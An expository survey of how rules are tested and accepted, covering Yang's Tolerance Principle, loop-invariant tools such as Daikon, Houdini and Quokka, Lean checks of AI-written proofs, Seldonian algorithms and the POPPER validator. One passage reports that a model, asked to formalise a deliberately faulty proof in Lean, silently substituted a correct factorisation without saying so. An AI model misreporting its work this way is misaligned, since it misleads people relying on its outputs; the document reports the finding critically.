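The permitted share of exceptions falls as the vocabulary grows because frequent words come first in the full list. The average search covers about 34% of a list of ten words but only 13% of a list of 1,000. A regular word is reached only after a search through all the exceptions, so in a large vocabulary they must make up a smaller share of the words for the rule to save time.

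The -ed rule has fewer exceptions than the limit allows. In a collection of speech to English-learning children, Yang found 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular, and the limit for that many verbs is 147 exceptions. The pattern in "sing" and "sang" has too many exceptions. Of eight verbs ending in -ing, three follow it and five, such as "bring" and "swing", do not, which is over the limit of three. This fits the finding that children often say "goed" but almost never invent forms such as "glang".

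A rule can meet Yang's limit but not Mikheev's, or the reverse. A rule that holds for five words out of nine is productive by Yang's limit, but scores only 0.24 by Mikheev's basic formula if each word counts once. A rule that holds for 850 words out of 1,000 scores 0.83, but has six more exceptions than Yang allows. Mikheev's formula estimates how often a rule will be right, whereas Yang's tests whether having the rule saves time.

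Yang also uses the principle to explain how children drop a bad rule without being corrected. English speakers say "give her a book" but not "donate her a book". Yang ranked verbs of giving by frequency and counted those that occur in this construction. Among the top 40, 30 do and 10 do not, which is just within the limit, so a young child should generalise and say things like "I delivered you pizzas". Among the top 50, 16 do not, which is more than the limit of 12. As the child's vocabulary grows, the rule therefore stops being productive, and the child uses only the verbs heard in the construction. The child doesn't need to be told that a sentence is wrong, because a verb's absence from the construction counts against the rule.

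### Splitting a rule that fails

Sometimes no single rule passes. German forms plurals with five main endings, and in Yang's count of 458 common nouns the most frequent, -(e)n, covers 172. That leaves 286 exceptions against a limit of 74. Belth, Payne and colleagues (2021), in *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity*, wrote a program that responds to such a failure by dividing the words and trying again:

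1. Take the most frequent ending in the current group of words. If its exceptions are within N / ln N, accept the rule and memorise the exceptions.
2. If not, find the feature, such as grammatical gender or a final sound, whose words agree most often on one ending. Split the group into words with and without that feature.
3. Repeat for each part. If no features are left, memorise the words.

Suppose 60 nouns out of 100 take a certain ending. The 40 exceptions exceed the limit of 21, so the rule fails. But if 45 of the 50 feminine nouns take the ending, a rule for feminine nouns alone has five exceptions against a limit of 12, and the program accepts it. The program tests the remaining nouns separately.

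From 1,000 English words, the program learned that the past tense adds a "t" sound after voiceless consonants, as in "walked", a "d" sound after voiced sounds, as in "played", and an extra syllable otherwise, as in "wanted". After accepting a rule, it also made a mistake typical of children, applying the rule to irregular verbs it had previously got right.

For German, Belth and colleagues ran the program on 500 samples of 400 nouns and compared its plurals of 24 invented nouns with people's. When the program did not know the invented nouns' gender, the two correlated significantly for four of the five endings. An earlier neural network, trained on about 22 times as many words, showed no significant correlation for any ending. However, the people had seen each noun with a neuter article, and when the program also treated the nouns as neuter, the match was worse, with negative correlations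 for -(e)n and -e. Belth and colleagues say that the article's effect on people is unknown.

The limit also becomes very lenient in the small groups that repeated splitting produces. A rule over five words may have three exceptions, so it can pass if only two words happen to agree. Mikheev's formula would give the same rule a score below zero. Each split is also another chance to accept a bad rule, as each retry is in AUTOLING. Statisticians handle this problem by controlling the error rate over many tests. Requiring a minimum number of supporting words would block the worst cases, much like the minimum coverage that some systems require of rules from language models.

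### Nine nouns and sixteen sentences

Researchers studying real languages have to estimate which words a child knows. *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (Schuler, Yang and Newport, 2016) avoided this by using an invented language with nine nouns, taught to 15 children aged five to eight. In one version, five nouns formed the plural with "ka" and each of the other four had its own marker. In the other, three took "ka" and six were exceptions. The limit for nine words is 4.1 exceptions, so children should form a general rule only in the first version.

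After hearing 72 sentences, the children had to form plurals of six new nouns. With four exceptions, they used "ka" 91.7% of the time, and six of the seven children used it every time. With six exceptions, they used it 16.9% of the time, and only one of the eight used it every time. (The abstract gives 100% for the first group, which doesn't match the body of the paper.) Twenty adults, by contrast, used "ka" 65% of the time with four exceptions and 52% with six, not significantly different from its share of the plural sentences they had heard (75% and 58%).

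The difference between the two groups of children is large, but it doesn't show that the cut-off lies at N / ln N. Schuler and colleagues did not test five exceptions, and a child who generalised any pattern covering most of the nouns would have behaved the same way. A 2023 experiment by Shi and Emond is more informative. *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026) reports that 14-month-old infants heard 16 sentences, some of which followed a word-order rule. For 16 sentences, the limit is 5.8 exceptions. The infants generalised the rule when there were five exceptions but not when there were six, although 10 of the 16 sentences, still a majority, then followed it.

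Together, the experiments are also evidence against a limit set at any fixed percentage. The older children accepted a rule that held for 56% of the nouns, and the infants rejected one that held for 62.5% of the sentences. A limit that tightens as N grows predicts this pattern, though the two groups differ greatly in age and task.

### Does the derivation explain the results?

The experiments used small values of N, for which ln N is a poor approximation of H_N. Yang acknowledges that putting the exact H_N into the final formula lowers the limit for nine nouns from four to three, which is wrong for these children. Going back to the comparison of search times gives a third set of limits.

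| Calculation | Limit for 9 nouns | Limit for 16 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| N / ln N | 4 | 5 |
| N / H_N | 3 | 4 |
| Search times compared exactly | 4 | 6 |

Children generalised a rule with four exceptions among nine words and with five among 16, but not with six exceptions in either case. Only N / ln N, the roughest approximation, fits all four results.

The word frequencies in the experiments are a further problem for the search-time explanation. In Schuler and colleagues' version with four exceptions, the regular nouns were the five most frequent. With Zipf's frequencies, searching a full list of the nine nouns takes 3.2 steps on average and using the rule takes 3.7, so the children should have memorised the nouns. In the infant experiment, all the items were equally frequent. Searching a full list of 16 takes 8.5 steps on average, and a rule is slightly faster even with 15 exceptions,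 so the infants should have generalised in both conditions. Yang himself points out that both experiments break the principle's assumptions, and calls it "unreasonably, and puzzlingly, effective". The results support N / ln N as a description of how many exceptions children accept, but they are evidence against search time as the reason.

Step 4 gives the exceptions a share e/N of all uses, which is right only if they are about as frequent as other words. *Morphological Irregularity Correlates with Frequency* (2019) also challenges this assumption, and in English the most frequent past tenses do tend to be irregular. Yang suggested that the correlation might be an accident of languages like English and said his theory didn't depend on it. However, the frequency of the exceptions changes the arithmetic. If the four exceptions among nine nouns are the most frequent words instead of the least,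 the average time with the rule falls from 3.7 steps to 2.5.

Wittenberg and Jackendoff, and separately Kapatsinski, doubted that people search word lists one item at a time, because the brain works in parallel. Yang replied in 2018 that a parallel brain can still produce serial behaviour, such as reciting the digits of π. He also cited data on almost 40,000 words in which a word's frequency rank predicted recognition time better than its frequency did. The data make an ordered search more plausible, but do not show that children compare two such searches when deciding whether to adopt a rule.

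### What counts as an exception

Another objection is that the limit depends on how the researcher counts exceptions. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) criticizes the principle for forcing the analyst to label each word as regular or exceptional. *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models* (2025) adds that a set of exceptions may form a smaller class with its own pattern, in which case the count is no longer well defined.

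N is open to dispute too. Goldberg argued that children could never learn the prefix in "pre-Watergate", because they hear it with so few of the nouns they know. Yang replied that a noun counts only once the child has relevant evidence about it, just as a verb heard only in the present tense doesn't count towards the -ed rule. But in his own analysis of "donate", he counts verbs against the rule because they are absent from the construction. Deciding which absences count against a rule requires first judging which words it could apply to.

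Yang accepts that someone has to specify the rule before counting, and asks for independent evidence that children could make the same distinctions. For German plurals, he cites studies in which children master gender before plural endings. In *A User’s Defense of the Tolerance Principle*, Yang (2023) also rejects the linguist Hans-Olav Enger's charge that he treats frequency as the only factor. These replies limit the researcher's choices but do not remove them, so the experiments with invented languages are better evidence than counts from real ones.

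Critics also dispute that rules are either productive or not. The Finnish study's model generalised even in the less productive noun classes, though less reliably. Kapatsinski's experiments with adults gave graded results, and Friedman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jarosz and others in which adults' generalisation depended on both the number of different words and how often each occurred. Yang answers that adults approach these tasks differently from children, as they did in Schuler's experiment. But he still maintains that the principle holds for learners of all ages, and the adult results make that hard to defend without explaining when adults follow it.

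Friedman and colleagues tested whether a small language model, BabyBERTa, has a cut-off like the infants'. They trained copies from scratch on invented six-word sentences, in which the last three words repeated the first three in a new order. Most sentences used one order and the exceptions used another. The model needed thousands of sentences to learn what infants had learned from 16 or fewer. Its accuracy declined gradually as exceptions increased, with no significant drop at Yang's limit of N / ln N, and often remained high when exceptions exceeded that limit. The model also learned more when it saw the same sentences ten times instead of four, although Yang's limit does not depend on repetition.

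The first test only compared the trained order with one the model had never seen, so a model could pass by learning both the rule and the exceptions. A second experiment removed this ambiguity by requiring the model to prefer the rule. The rule was that a string of 16 binary digits starts with 1, and the exceptions started with 0. Accuracy again declined gradually. This is evidence against Yang's proposal to apply the principle to every kind of learner, but the principle may still describe children.

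## Program invariants checked by proof

A word-formation rule can be useful despite many exceptions, but a rule about a computer program may have to hold every time, because a single violation can crash the program. A program's text determines how it will behave on any input, so the verifier can sometimes prove a rule for all possible runs instead of testing a few.

Many such rules are *loop invariants*. A loop is a block of instructions that a program repeats, and a loop invariant is a statement that holds before the loop and after every pass through it. Suppose a loop starts with x = y = 0 and, while x is below 10, adds 1 to x and 2 to y. Then "y = 2x" is an invariant. It holds at the start because both sides are 0, and it stays true because each pass adds 2 to both sides.

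A verifier can use an invariant to prove something about the loop's result. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quokka*, give the standard method, which has three checks:

1. The invariant holds before the first pass.
2. If it holds before a pass, it also holds after that pass.
3. When the loop ends, it implies the property that the verifier is trying to prove.

The first two checks cover any number of passes, so the verifier doesn't have to run the loop. The third fails if the invariant is true but too weak. In an example from Wei and colleagues, the verifier must prove that a variable x does not end up as 700. This follows if x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, because 700 is a multiple of 7, but not if x is only known to be positive.

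### Statements that no test run has contradicted

Daikon, a program from the late 1990s, finds candidate invariants by recording the values of a program's variables during a set of test runs and reporting the statements that held every time. These include statements that a variable is constant, is never zero, stays within a range or is a linear function of another variable (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007, *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*).

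A single run of the loop above gives Daikon 11 pairs of values, from (0, 0) to (10, 20). The second pair, (1, 2), rules out "y = x". Daikon would keep "y = 2x" and "y is at most 20" because both hold for all 11 pairs.

Both are true, but only because this loop does the same thing on every run. Suppose the loop instead stopped when x reached a number chosen by the user, and no test used a number above 10. Daikon could still report that y is at most 20, but a user who chose 11 would get 22. Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues acknowledged in *Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (1999) that accuracy depends on the quality and completeness of the test cases, so Daikon's output is a list of "likely" invariants.

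### Statements that a proof tool can establish

Houdini keeps a candidate annotation only if a proof tool can establish it. Flanagan and Leino built Houdini at Compaq to support ESC/Java, an existing checker that looks for possible errors in Java programs, such as reading past the end of an array (*Houdini, an Annotation Assistant for ESC/Java*, 2000). ESC/Java checks each method (a named block of code) separately, so it relies on annotations that state what the other methods require and return. Programmers were reluctant to write these annotations, and could annotate a few hundred lines of old code an hour by hand.

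Houdini generates the annotations from templates. For example, it compares each whole-number variable belonging to an object with the ones declared before it and with constants such as −1, 0 and 1, using all six comparisons from "less than" to "greater than". Many of these guesses contradict one another, which does no harm because ESC/Java will reject at least one of any contradictory pair. Houdini then proceeds as follows:

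1. Run ESC/Java on the program with all the remaining candidates in place.
2. Remove every candidate that ESC/Java cannot establish.
3. Repeat until a run removes nothing.

The repetition is necessary because ESC/Java assumes the other candidates are true while it checks each one, and some may be false. Houdini's annotations describe methods and objects, but the same procedure works for a loop. Suppose the candidates for the loop above are "x lies between 0 and 10", "y = x" and "y is at most 20".

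| Round | Candidates at the start | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, y = x, y ≤ 20 | y = x | If x and y are equal before a pass, they differ after it |
| 2 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10, y ≤ 20 | y ≤ 20 | If y is 20 before a pass, it is 22 after it |
| 3 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 10 | nothing | |

In the first round, "y is at most 20" passes only because the proof tool also assumes the false candidate "y = x". If y equals x and x is below 10, then y is at most 9, and one iteration raises it to at most 11. Once "y = x" is removed, nothing connects y to x, so the tool has to allow for a state such as x = 5 and y = 20, from which an iteration would raise y to 22.

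The program never reaches that state, and "y is at most 20" is true. But proving it requires "y = 2x", which is not on the original list. If it is added, Houdini still drops "y = x" in the first round but keeps the other three. Before any pass, x is at most 9, so y is at most 18, and the pass leaves y at no more than 20.

A rejection by Houdini therefore shows only that the candidate does not follow from the others that remain, not that it is false. A counterexample given to L* proves the conjecture wrong, provided the teacher is right, but Houdini's "counterexample" may be a state that never occurs. Proposing more candidates may save a true candidate that was wrongly rejected. Flanagan and Leino report that the final set is always the largest subset of the candidates that ESC/Java can establish together, so extra candidates should never make Houdini lose a good one, though they do take time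 to check.

Daikon's typical error is to accept a false invariant and Houdini's is to reject a true one, so it makes sense to combine their methods. Flanagan and Leino built a prototype that first ran the program and discarded any candidate invariant that a run contradicted, which left far fewer for ESC/Java to check.

### Houdini on real programs

Flanagan and Leino tried Houdini on four programs that people had already tested and used. The table compares how many warnings ESC/Java gave without annotations and with the annotations Houdini produced.

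| Program | Lines | Warnings without Houdini | Warnings with Houdini | What people found on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java2Html | 500 | 56 | 11 | 4 real errors |
| WebSampler | 2,000 | 252 | 41 | 3 real errors |
| PachyClient | 11,000 | 1,250 | 545 | 2 weaknesses worth fixing, from about a dozen warnings |
| Cobalt | 36,000 | 3,615 | 774 | 3 real errors, from 100 warnings |

Houdini removed between 56% and 84% of the warnings, and the remaining ones revealed errors that ordinary testing had missed. Java2Html, for instance, crashed on any line longer than 1,024 characters. But most of the warnings people inspected in Cobalt were false alarms, and finding three errors took nine hours.

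Houdini generated 25,703 candidates for Cobalt and kept 31% of them. The share was much higher for some templates, such as 79% for statements that a variable always refers to an actual object. Some of the candidates it kept were useless, such as the statement that an array's length is at least −1. The run took 62 hours, far more than the 16 that Flanagan and Leino considered acceptable.

A major cause of the false alarms was that Houdini had never generated the right annotation. Its templates do not join statements with "or". One of Flanagan and Leino's examples is a method that stores an item at position j of a list and returns whatever was there before. Houdini can't form the annotation "either j is a new position or the method returns an actual object" from its two halves. Leaving out "or" keeps the maximum number of rounds proportional to the number of candidates instead of letting it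 grow exponentially.

A person can add the missing annotation by hand and run Houdini again. One addition may let Houdini keep several other candidates it would otherwise remove, as "y = 2x" did for "y is at most 20". The person has to see why Houdini removed a candidate to know what to add. Flanagan and Leino were surprised to find that showing the removed candidates, with the reasons, was the most important part of the user interface. Lahiri and Vanegue (2010), in *ExplainHoudini*, made the same point about old code with thousands of procedures and long call chains.

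Houdini can also accept incorrect annotations, because ESC/Java misses some errors by design and because parts of a program may be unavailable for checking. When Houdini cannot analyse a library's code, it has to make assumptions about how the library behaves. Optimistic assumptions, such as that the library always returns an actual object, left 774 warnings for Cobalt, compared with 2,037 under pessimistic ones. But some of the missing warnings may have been about real errors.

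Houdini makes only consistent guesses about libraries. Suppose it guessed both that a library method returns a negative number and that it returns zero or more. With no library code to check, ESC/Java could refute neither guess. It would conclude that the method never returns, and so would not check the code that follows each call.

### Candidates from a language model

A language model can read the program and propose an invariant that no template covers. In Quokka, the system that Wei and colleagues built, the model proposes one invariant at the start of a loop. A conventional verifier called UAutomizer then tries to answer two questions in parallel:

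- Does the proposed invariant hold on every run?
- If it does hold, does the program have the property that someone wants to prove?

If both answers are yes, Quokka has proved the property. If the property fails even on runs where the invariant holds, the property is false. In all other cases Quokka returns no verdict. A bad proposal therefore wastes time but cannot lead to a wrong verdict, as long as UAutomizer's answers are correct.

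Wei and colleagues tested nine models on 866 programs from a software verification competition. The table shows four of the models. The last two columns give the number of programs that Quokka solved within the time limit but UAutomizer alone did not.

| Model | Proved invariants | Extra programs solved in 60 seconds | Extra programs solved in 500 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 |
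| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 |

GPT-5.2 proposed a provable invariant for 82% of the programs, but these invariants rarely helped UAutomizer solve a program it couldn't solve alone. The main benefit was speed. With eight proposals per program instead of one, the number of additional programs solved, compared with UAutomizer alone, rose to 25 with a 60-second limit and three with a 500-second limit. Quokka with GPT-5.2 also solved 24 programs from a separate set of hard ones, none of which UAutomizer could solve alone in ten minutes.

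Wei and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the verifier ran out of time, to see why so many proposals failed to help. Only seven of the invariants were wrong. In 23 cases the model had repeated the property to be proved, exactly or nearly, and in nine it had proposed something trivial. Five invariants were strong but too hard to prove in time. In the other six cases, the invariant was correct but the property was false.

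The time limit is in effect part of the blocking criterion, and it also causes false rejections. When Wei and colleagues raised the limit from 500 seconds to 1,200, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 761 programs, up from 710. Raising it to 1,800 added only two more. The wording of an invariant also affects how long a proof takes. In an example from *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026), a language model replaced a long list of cases with a compact range, and verification became 3.47 times faster.

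### Using a failed proof

Several other systems, unlike Quokka, have the model repair a failed proposal. The best repair depends on which of the three checks failed. The model should weaken or replace a statement that is false before the first pass, and strengthen one that does not imply the desired property at the end. A failure in the middle check is ambiguous, as it was for Houdini, because the statement may be false, or it may be true but need another statement, such as "y = 2x", to prove it.

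*Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) describes a system that adds counterexamples from failed checks to the next prompt. With reasoning models such as o3-mini, it solved every problem in Code2Inv, a benchmark of small programs. The paper attributes the gain mainly to the choice of model, so the perfect score is not strong evidence that the feedback helps.

Wei and colleagues describe three earlier systems with more elaborate repairs. LEMUR can treat an invariant it has not yet proved as a new goal and ask the model for another invariant to support it, which would save "y is at most 20" from rejection. Loopy filters the model's proposals with a version of Houdini and has the model repair candidates. LaM4Inv splits proposals into parts, discards the bad ones and recombines the rest with "and" or "or", so it can build the kind of statement Houdini could not.

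Wei and colleagues argue that better models make this machinery less necessary. Their best evidence is the comparison between Quokka and LEMUR, since both used UAutomizer and GPT-5.2. Quokka solved 24 of the hard programs, while LEMUR solved 20 and took longer on average. The comparison with Loopy is less informative because Loopy relies on a verifier that cannot find invariants by itself. UAutomizer can, so it may supply another invariant that the proof needs but the model did not generate.

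### A true theorem that is not the one you wanted

A proof tool checks the statement it is given, but a person has to make sure it is the right statement. Suppose the programmer uses the final value of y as an index into a Java array of 20 entries, numbered 0 to 19. The verifier can prove that y is at most 20, but the program will still crash because y ends at 20. The programmer should have asked for a proof that y is at most 19, and that proof would have failed.

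Mathematicians have the same problem with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a Lean version. (The lower number in its title reflects three withdrawals.)

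OpenAI withdrew those three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of an argument with a wrong sign.

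Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version, which are more than half. The 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised in the first days are about 2% of the release, but this counts only the problems found by then.

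A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model worked on the problem for about 88 hours, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the resulting Lean code with the written proof.

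The first example of the problem uses school-level algebra. The claim, which is true, is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. A deliberately faulty proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. When asked to write this proof in Lean, GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might think the faulty proof was sound.

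Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to how such translations are produced. The model revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and Lean checks only whether the proof establishes the formal statement. If the written argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different argument.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, Bastounis and colleagues found a step that bounds the derivatives of one function up to order m using derivatives of another up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. In a second step, the paper and the Lean code differ in both the bound and the argument for it. They claim only that the Lean code does not show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong.

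Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean verified the theorem, but the written proof still needs ordinary peer review.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because it may require resolving ambiguities that depend on unsolvable problems. This claim concerns the worst case, and particular mismatches can be easy to find. When they asked GPT-6 Astra about the two steps in the Navier–Stokes paper, it identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes. But they had told it which passages they suspected, so this is weak evidence that it would find such mismatches unprompted.

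To rely on the theorem alone, a person needs to read its formal statement and the definitions behind it, and confirm that the proof adds no assumptions and does not use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author skip a step. To build on the bound with m + 4 derivatives, they would have to check the written argument themselves.

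## Acceptance tests with a stated error rate

A verifier has to estimate from data how often an insulin dosing rule will leave a patient with dangerously low blood sugar. A proof can't show this, even if it covers every run of the program. Because the data may be misleading, some verifiers keep the probability of accepting a harmful candidate at or below a limit the user chooses, such as 5%.

### Returning "No Solution Found"

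Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, a 2019 paper in Science, called programs with this property *Seldonian algorithms*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of harm, g, which is above zero when the harm is unacceptable, and a permitted risk, δ. If D is the data and a(D) is what the algorithm returns, the requirement is

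Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

For a rule that may fail in at most 5% of cases, g would be its failure rate minus 5%. The paper's regression algorithms work as follows:

1. Put 20% of the data in one part and 80% in another.
2. On the smaller part, the learner looks for the most accurate candidate that it expects to pass the safety test.
3. On the larger part, the verifier calculates an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm.
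4. If the bound is within the limit, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The verifier therefore blocks a harmless candidate if there is too little data to show that it is harmless. This is reasonable when the user already has something that works and can keep using it. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not suit applications that need a new decision every time. They also note that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" meets the requirement.

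If the algorithm is run repeatedly on fresh data, at most 5% of the runs will return a harmful candidate. As with error-free tests, this 5% is not the chance that an accepted candidate is harmful.

### How many tests Hoeffding's inequality requires

The verifier can calculate its bound with *Hoeffding's inequality*, which holds for independent measurements with any distribution, provided they lie within a known range:

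upper bound = average + b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

Here m is the number of tests and b is the width of the range. If each test scores 0 for a success and 1 for a failure, b is 1 and the average is the share of failures.

Suppose a candidate fails in 2% of its tests, the limit is 5%, and the user wants 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05.

| Tests | Failures | Margin added | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
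| 100 | 2 | 12.2 points | 14.2% | No Solution Found |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.9 points | 5.9% | No Solution Found |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.2 points | 3.2% | Accepted |

The margin has to shrink to three percentage points, which requires m = ln(20) / (2 × 0.03²), or about 1,665 tests. Halving the distance between the failure rate and the limit would quadruple the number of tests required.

These figures assume that exactly 2% of the tests fail. If 2% is the candidate's true failure rate, slightly more than 2% of the tests in a sample will often fail, and with 1,665 tests the verifier would reject the candidate about half the time. The verifier would need roughly 2,350 tests to accept it 95% of the time.

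Hoeffding's inequality requires more tests here than an exact calculation for pass-or-fail tests, which would accept a candidate with four failures in 200. For a candidate with no failures, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 tests, while the formula for error-free tests requires 59. The inequality requires more because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare. But it also works for measurements that aren't pass or fail, such as the size of a prediction error.

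Student's t-test is an alternative that needs less data. It estimates the margin from how much the measurements vary, and assumes that their average is approximately normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* if its guarantee depends on an assumption that, like this one, is reasonable but not strictly true.

The assumption can fail badly when harm is rare. Suppose a rule fails in 6% of cases, which is over the limit, and the verifier runs only 30 tests. The rule has about a 16% chance of passing them all. The measurements then don't vary, so the t-test adds no margin, estimates the failure rate as zero and accepts the rule. The risk of accepting this rule is about three times the stated 5%. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm therefore needs a minimum number of tests, or a different bound, when harm is rare.

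### Job applicants, students and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first simulated job applicants from two groups. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and an applicant's résumé score is their aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate prediction of aptitude from the résumé alone is two thirds of the score. The average prediction is therefore 0.67 for group A, which is 0.33 too low, and −0.67 for group B, which is 0.33 too high. The average errors differ by 0.67 between the groups even though the data are unbiased and the rule is the best available by the usual measure of accuracy, and more data would not close this gap.

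The researchers set a limit of 0.1 on this difference and allowed a 5% risk of exceeding it. They later applied the same measure to predictions of university grades from entrance exams, using real data from 43,303 Brazilian students. In another experiment, the algorithm adjusted the insulin doses of a simulated diabetes patient. The table shows how often each algorithm returned a candidate instead of "No Solution Found".

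| Experiment | Bound | Amount of data | Runs that returned a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Hoeffding | about 300,000 people | about half |
| Job applicants | t-test | about 10,000 people | about half |
| Student grades | t-test | 43,302 people | all |
| Insulin, limit on low blood sugar | t-test | about 1 month | some |
| Insulin, limit on low blood sugar | t-test | about 5 months | all |
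| Insulin, limit on high blood sugar | t-test | up to a year | none |

With job applicants, the Hoeffding version never exceeded the limit in 200 trials at each sample size, but it needed about 30 times as much data as the t-test version. The t-test version also kept its error rate below 5%.

For the students, standard methods favoured men by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points on a four-point scale. The quasi-Seldonian algorithms kept the difference to 0.03 or less, within the limit of 0.05, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. The researchers ran the algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. Any two runs therefore shared almost all of their data, which makes the figure of "all" for this experiment less impressive than it looks.

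In another experiment, algorithms predicted whether a student's grades would average at least 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. In 250 trials at each sample size, the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian versions stayed below the 5% error rate for all five. Two existing fairness methods each violated at least one definition, and with small samples they often violated even the definitions they were designed to satisfy.

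In the insulin experiment, a formula sets the dose before each meal:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR

CF and CR are numbers that a doctor has to tune for each patient. With a glucose level of 158, a target of 108, 60 grams of carbohydrates, CF = 12.5 and CR = 10, the dose is (158 − 108)/12.5 + 60/10 = 10 units. The doctor proposes a range for each number, and each day the patient uses different values within those ranges. The verifier then tests whether each of the learner's 27 narrower pairs of ranges would make low blood sugar worse than under the doctor's ranges.

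The quasi-Seldonian algorithm never made low blood sugar worse in 200 trials at each amount of data. A version without the safety test often did when it had little data, and it needed about 75 days of data to be safe in 95% of trials. By then the quasi-Seldonian algorithm was also returning candidates frequently, so the guarantee caused little delay.

However, the algorithm often increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, because the researchers had not set a limit on it. When they added one, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 candidates and found that each either broke the new limit or made the treatment worse overall, so the refusals were correct. A user without access to the simulator could not have known whether to collect more data or propose different candidates, because the algorithm returns the same answer in both situations.

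### Combining evidence from several experiments

A Seldonian algorithm needs a number that measures the harm, but many scientific hypotheses have no single measurement. "Gene A regulates substance B", for example, has many consequences that a biologist could test in different ways. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a verifier for such hypotheses called POPPER, after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their hypotheses.

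POPPER uses two agents, programs in which a language model plans a task and carries it out step by step. One agent designs an experiment, and the other writes and runs the code for it. In the published version, the experiments are analyses of existing data sets.

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the *null hypothesis*, the claim that the gene does not regulate the substance. It accepts the original hypothesis if it succeeds and otherwise leaves it unvalidated, but never declares it false.

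Each experiment produces a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. Stopping at the first p-value below 10% would raise the risk of error above 10%, because each experiment, like each of AUTOLING's retries, is another chance to err. With five independent experiments, the risk is about 41%.

POPPER instead converts each p-value into an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The conversion is

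e = κ × p^(κ−1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published example matches κ = 0.5, which makes e = 0.5/√p. If the null hypothesis is true, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the average of 0.5/√p over that range is exactly 1.

An e-value works like the return on a fair bet against the null hypothesis. Someone who starts with $1 and stakes everything on each experiment in turn ends up with the product of the returns. If the null hypothesis is true, they will have $1 on average whenever they stop. They can reach $10 at most a tenth of the time, since otherwise the average would exceed $1. POPPER therefore accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted risk, so the threshold is 10 when α = 0.1. The agents can look at the results so far before choosing the next experiment or stopping.

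In one example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

| Round | What the experiment looks for | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and others in the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Correlation between the activity of ZAP70 and genes in that pathway, across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
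| 3 | Effects of variants that change ZAP70's activity | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 4 | Links between rare variants of ZAP70 and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.06 | 30.7 |

Round 3 produced no p-value, but the published total of 30.78 matches the factors only if round 3 counted as 0.5. The product passes 10 in round 4, so POPPER accepts the hypothesis.

This flexibility reduces statistical power. An ordinary single test at the 10% level needs a p-value of 0.1, but POPPER needs a p-value of 0.0025 to reach 10 with a single e-value.

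### When an experiment tests the wrong claim

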